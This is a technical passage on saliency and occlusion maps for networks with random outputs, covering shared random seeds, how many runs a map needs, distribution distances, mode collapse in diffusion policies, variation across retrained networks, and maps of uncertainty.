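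When a network's output varies from run to run, we can average the outputs and compute one gradient saliency map, or compute a map for each run and average the maps. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) proved in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* that the order makes almost no difference in networks with ReLU for gradients, integrated gradients and the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Averaging the maps avoids having to hold every sampled version of the network in memory at once, which a map of the average output would require. The order doesn't matter for occlusion either, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

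The equality no longer holds if the map discards signs. Suppose the derivative for one pixel is +1 in half of the runs and −1 in the other half. The average derivative is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1. Grad-CAM's ReLU step causes the same problem. To map the average output, a tester should therefore average before taking the absolute value or applying ReLU.

### Using the same random numbers for both images

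Here are the distances in metres that an imaginary planner covers with four sets of random numbers, A to D:

```
random numbers      A     B     C     D
obstacle visible    20    26    23    31
obstacle covered    22    28    25    33
```

Within each column the obstacle shortens the plan by exactly 2 metres. A tester who used set A for the visible obstacle and set D for the covered one would measure a shortening of 13 metres. With set B for the visible obstacle and set A for the covered one, the obstacle would seem to lengthen the plan by 4 metres.

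If σ is the standard deviation of the output on each image, and ρ is the correlation between the two outputs when they share random numbers, the variance of the measured difference is

- 2σ²/N with separate random numbers, and
- 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N with shared ones.

A correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to a tenth, so a tenth as many runs give the same precision. In the example, the correlation is 1, so a single pair of runs is enough.

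In the Check-Up, Yang and colleagues fixed DiffusionDrive's seed so that each run used the same noise, but they don't describe doing this for Alpamayo-1.5. Different noise between runs would exaggerate how far erasing a pedestrian moved the plan, so it would not undermine their finding that pedestrians moved the plans very little.

A fixed seed gives only one set of random numbers, and an object may matter with some sets and not with others. These differences tend to average out over hundreds of scenes. For a single scene, the tester needs several sets and has to use each one for both the original and the occluded image. When Panda and colleagues erased objects from street photographs, the objects' order of importance changed between seeds. Either some objects matter only in some runs, or the noise could be larger than the differences between objects, and a single run per object isn't enough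 to tell which.

The same seed doesn't always give the planning stage the same random numbers, either. A random number generator produces its numbers in sequence. Suppose a model picks the words of its explanation at random before it plans. If an edited image leads to a longer explanation, the model uses more numbers on words, and planning starts later in the sequence. The tester can avoid this by storing the planning noise separately and using it in both runs.

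### What a map costs

Suppose covering a patch lowers the probability of braking from 0.60 to 0.55. The number of runs needed for each image, with separate random numbers, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are standard for a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time. With these probabilities, n is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475)/0.0025, or about 1,530. An occlusion map with 625 patches therefore needs 626 × 1,530 runs, or nearly a million, instead of 626. Large effects need far fewer runs. By the same formula, detecting a drop from 0.9 to 0.2 takes about four runs per image.

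Even a million runs would leave many false alarms, because a 5% test would flag about 31 of the 625 patches if none of them had any effect. Dividing the 5% among all the patches removes most of these errors but increases the number of runs needed to about 4,500 per image, or 2.8 million for the map.

Using the same random numbers for the original and covered images can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In the best case, covering the patch stops the car from braking in 5% of the runs and never makes it brake when it otherwise wouldn't. Six changes in that direction are then enough to pass a 5% significance test, because six flips of a fair coin all land the same way only 3% of the time. For an 80% chance of seeing at least six such changes, the tester needs about 160 runs per image instead of 1,530.

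The computing time also depends on where the randomness enters the network. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner called EnDfuser, which processes the camera and lidar input once and then produces 128 paths at the same time, each from different noise. On one graphics card it did this about 29 times a second, almost as fast as it produced a single path. At 128 paths per pass, 1,530 samples take 12 passes, and the map with nearly a million samples takes a little over four minutes. A network with dropout in every layer can't save time this way, because each run has to repeat the whole calculation.

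### Left or right

Averaging over runs can hide a large effect. Suppose a planner passes an obstacle 2 metres to the left in half of the runs and 2 metres to the right in the other half. Its average sideways offset is 0. When a patch covers the obstacle, the planner drives straight ahead every time, so the average is still 0. D(r) is therefore 0 and the map is blank at the obstacle, although the obstacle is the only reason the car swerves.

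Some networks do this averaging themselves. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper on training diffusion policies, places an agent midway between goals on opposite sides. A policy that can express only one preferred action, with some spread around it, averages the two directions and hardly moves, whereas the diffusion policy heads for one goal or the other. PilotNet's training has a similar weakness because it minimised the squared difference between the network's steering and the driver's. If drivers in the same situation passed an obstacle on the left and right equally often, driving straight at it would give the smallest average error. A blank map would then be correct, since the obstacle would not affect the steering.

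If a planner steers left in some runs and right in others, the tester has to compare the distributions of its outputs for the two images. To compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the tester finds the share of runs at or below each possible offset for each image, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance between paired offsets, after sorting both lists and pairing them in order. For offsets of −2, −2, 2 and 2 metres against four zeros, the Wasserstein distance is 2 metres.

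The table compares these measures in two cases. In one, covering the region makes the planner drive straight ahead. In the other, it makes the offset random, with every value between 3.46 metres left and 3.46 metres right equally likely:

| Measure | Covered: straight ahead | Covered: random offset |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the average | 0 m | 0 m |
| Change in the standard deviation | 2 m | 0 m |
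| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Wasserstein distance | 2 m | 0.89 m |

The standard deviation detects the loss of the swerve but misses the random offsets, some of which would hit the obstacle. Wintel and colleagues found a similar limit in EnDfuser, whose planned speeds sometimes clustered around several values. They concluded that variance can't capture this and suggested measures such as entropy or the number of peaks. Of the two distances in the table, Wasserstein is more useful for driving because it is in metres. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would still be 0.5 if the planner swerved by only 2 centimetres.

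Whole paths can't be sorted from left to right, so they need another measure. Averaging the distance between covered and uncovered runs isn't enough, because two sets of runs on the *same* image would already be 2 metres apart on average in the left-or-right example. The energy distance subtracts this internal spread:

E(r) = 2 · avg‖X − Y‖ − avg‖X − X′‖ − avg‖Y − Y′‖

X and X′ are independent runs on the uncovered image, Y and Y′ are independent runs on the covered one, and ‖·‖ is the average distance between two paths. In the example with straight driving, E(r) is 2 × 2 − 2 − 0, or 2 metres.

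With a limited number of runs, these distances are rarely exactly zero, even for a region that doesn't matter. The tester can find the noise level by doing a second set of runs on the uncovered image with fresh random numbers and measuring the distance between the two sets of outputs.

With very large samples, by contrast, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects differences too small to matter. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem when comparing retrained classifiers in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*. They instead used the trimming level, which is roughly the smallest share of outputs that a tester has to discount before two distributions look the same. If covering a patch changed the plan completely in 5% of runs and had no effect on the rest, the trimming level would be about 5%. They applied it to each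 network's scores over a whole test set, so two networks would look identical if they differed only in having the scores for two images swapped. Applying it to many runs on one image avoids that problem.

### Mapping the spread itself

A tester can also cover regions and measure how the spread of the plans changes, to see which regions make the planner less certain. Wintel and colleagues provide some evidence that the spread depends on the scene. They drove EnDfuser along 36 simulated routes and examined the 100 moments when its planned speeds varied most. In 83 of these, the car was interacting with other road users, and in the other 17 they could see no clear cause.

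They sorted these moments by eye and did not remove the other road users to check whether the spread shrank. They did test whether the spread was useful for driving, by making the car brake whenever the spread passed a threshold. The driving score rose from 76.4 to 78.1 on one benchmark and fell from 62.6 to 61.9 on another. Repeated evaluations varied by about five points, so neither change is good evidence that the braking rule had an effect.

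### Planners that sample but always choose the same side

The output of a network that draws random numbers may vary much less than its designers intended. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (October 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained diffusion policies to push a T-shaped block that starts half a turn from its target. Pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise works equally well, and the team included a mirror image of every demonstration in each training batch. They trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed.

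On average, each network chose its preferred direction in 97.6% of its attempts. Eight of the ten networks went the same way in all 50 attempts, but the preferred direction differed between seeds. A map of the image can't explain a network's preference, because another network with the same design and training data turned the other way on the same image.

Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse largely to averaging. In training, the network learns to remove noise from demonstrated movements. When there is enough noise, clockwise and anticlockwise movements look alike, and the guess with the smallest squared error lies between them. The team also built a mathematically ideal denoiser directly from the demonstrations. It separates the two directions as the noise falls, and it produced both about equally often. At the noise level where the directions begin to separate, the trained networks responded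 to the difference between them only 5.6% as strongly as the ideal denoiser did. With a response that weak, small accidents of training could push every run in the same direction.

To fix this, the team paired each demonstrated movement with similar noise during training instead of random noise. This raised the response to about 45% of the ideal. In three simulated tasks with two options, the less favoured option became 6 to 14.6 times as common.

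### One bit in one weight

Retraining can change a network's answers even if almost nothing in the training changes. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 training runs for each. Pairs of networks that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of the test images, and pairs that differed only in the order of arithmetic on the graphics processor disagreed on 10.5%.

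They then changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training data, the changed network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than 10 percentage points. By the end of training both were about 90% accurate, but over many repetitions these one-bit changes produced roughly as much variation as any other source. Training evidently amplifies even the smallest difference, so fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same network. Engineers also have to keep the order of arithmetic constant, which slowed cuDNN's operations by about 15%.

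These experiments compared only predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, by Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (September 2026), compared both predictions and maps. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many models that do a task about equally well in different ways. The researchers trained pools of 100 networks, kept those with nearly the best accuracy, and counted the test images on which at least two of them disagreed. On CIFAR-10, these made up as much as about half of the images. The figure is much higher than Summers and Dinneen's because an image counts even if only one network in the pool gives a different prediction.

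The comparison used only cases in which two networks gave the same answer for the same image. It measured how many of the most important pixels the two maps shared, using occlusion, gradient saliency, integrated gradients and LRP. The maps could differ noticeably even though the answers agreed. Different initial weights generally caused the most disagreement for tabular data, while the source of randomness made less difference for images.

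Apicella and colleagues suggest that maps are more likely to agree by accident because images have so many pixels. That seems doubtful for the measure they used, since the top 10% of pixels in two random rankings overlap by 10% on average, however many pixels the image has.

### How much do the maps of retrained networks agree?

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, give figures for eight kinds of saliency map, though not for occlusion. They trained the same design, Inception V3, twice on chest X-rays, and also trained a different design, DenseNet121. They measured the similarity of the maps on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no similarity in structure:

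| Condition and networks compared | Most similar maps | Least similar maps |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, same design | 0.643 (XRAI) | 0.176 (SmoothGrad) |
| Collapsed lung, two designs | 0.487 (XRAI) | 0.169 (gradient saliency) |
| Pneumonia, same design | 0.836 (XRAI) | 0.270 (SmoothGrad) |
| Pneumonia, two designs | 0.754 (XRAI) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) |

For comparison, Arun and colleagues trained pairs of networks to mark the abnormality directly. The paired networks' outputs had a similarity of 0.976 for collapsed lungs and 0.802 for pneumonia.

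XRAI, which ranks whole regions instead of single pixels, agreed best in every row. But when the team replaced all of the network's weights with random numbers, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than maps of different X-rays resemble one another. Part of its agreement may come from the method and the X-ray rather than from what the two networks learned. High agreement is good evidence only for a method whose maps change when the weights change.

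Low agreement is also ambiguous, because the two networks may rely on different parts of the image, so their maps should differ, or the method may add its own noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates these causes for Shapley values on tabular data. It keeps the explanation method's random seed fixed while retraining the model, then keeps the model fixed while changing the method's seed. On two smaller datasets, most of the disagreement generally came from retraining, while on two larger ones, more came from the explanation method.

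The same check works for images. RISE draws random masks, so it can give different maps for the same network, whereas a plain sliding patch gives the same map every time if the network is fixed. If the sliding-patch maps of two retrained networks differ, the networks respond differently to the covered images, although they may only differ in how they react to the grey square itself.

Retraining can change whether a type of map works. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) trained vision transformers on the same data with three different seeds and sorted the results by how well individual image patches explained the output. In one configuration, the three seeds each produced a different outcome, which the paper calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable.

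Patterns over many images appear to be more stable than single maps. Achara and colleagues retrained all the networks in their OSCAR method with different seeds, and the correlations between regional rankings hardly changed. The rankings are based on whole sets of aligned images, which averages out much of the variation between individual maps. The training data also contained a very strong shortcut that every copy could learn, so results for a weaker cue might be less stable.

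### Maps with error bars

When a network produces many maps, a tester can show how much they vary. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro run a network many times with dropout on, or train several copies, and draw a map for each run or copy. From these maps they compute three images, which show each pixel's mean, standard deviation, and coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

The coefficient of variation is hard to interpret because it is large wherever the mean is close to zero. A background pixel with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a coefficient of 2, while an important pixel with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a coefficient of 0.2. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also found that Guided Backpropagation had low uncertainty. The method's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of an ImageNet network, so low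 variation between runs may only mean that the maps depend little on the weights.

A mean map can also blend different strategies, just as averaging left and right gives straight ahead. Bykov and colleagues therefore used SpRAy, the method from the horse-tag study, to group the maps of a *single* image. They found seven groups for a picture of trousers and a small network with dropout left on. They also propose an intersection map, which keeps what the sampled maps have in common, and a union map, which shows everything the different strategies use.

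In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) tested whether such error bars are sensible. Randomising a network's weights or training it on shuffled labels makes its maps meaningless, so their uncertainty should rise. On a dataset of house prices, only ensembles of separately trained networks passed consistently. With Flipout, a method that draws the weights at random for each run, the uncertainty consistently fell as more layers were randomised.

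On CIFAR-10, they measured only whether the maps had changed, and concluded that dropout passed with both Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients. For integrated gradients, the standard-deviation map of their example image became almost blank as they randomised the weights. This means uncertainty fell rather than rose, so the dropout result is much weaker than the one for ensembles.

### Which pixels make the network uncertain?

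Other methods try to explain the uncertainty of the prediction. They run the network many times with dropout on, make an attribution map for each run, and take the variance at each pixel as that pixel's contribution to the uncertainty.

A map of attribution variance can mislead when cues substitute for each other. Suppose a network's score is always 4, but dropout makes it take the whole score from the left lane line in half of the runs and from the right lane line in the other half. Each line's attribution switches between 0 and 4, so its variance is 4. The map then shows two strong sources of uncertainty, although the output never changes. The full calculation includes the covariance between the lines, which is −4 and is counted twice, giving 4 + 4 − 4 − 4 = 0. The methods omit the covariance because a map has only one value per pixel.

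In March 2026, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues evaluated such methods in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*. They combined two ways of adding randomness with several attribution methods and scored the results on eight measures. They tested small networks on a table of wine measurements and images of handwritten digits.

When each calculation on the wine data was repeated with different seeds, the correlation between feature rankings was above 0.96 for integrated gradients, LRP and gradient times input, but at most 0.13 for LIME and sampled Shapley values. The last two methods sample at random themselves, so their own noise is included in the variance meant to describe the network.

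On the digits, all the methods repeated almost perfectly but did badly on a test of whether their maps point to the right place. Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of 25 randomly chosen patches in each image, expecting those patches to rise in the ranking of uncertain regions, but on average they fell for every method. Either the maps missed the uncertainty or the inverted patches never made the network uncertain, and the test doesn't show which. A second measure of the same property ranked the images almost independently of this one. They left methods based purely on covering pixels out of the digit experiment because those took too much computation, so the experiment provides no evidence about occlusion maps of uncertainty.
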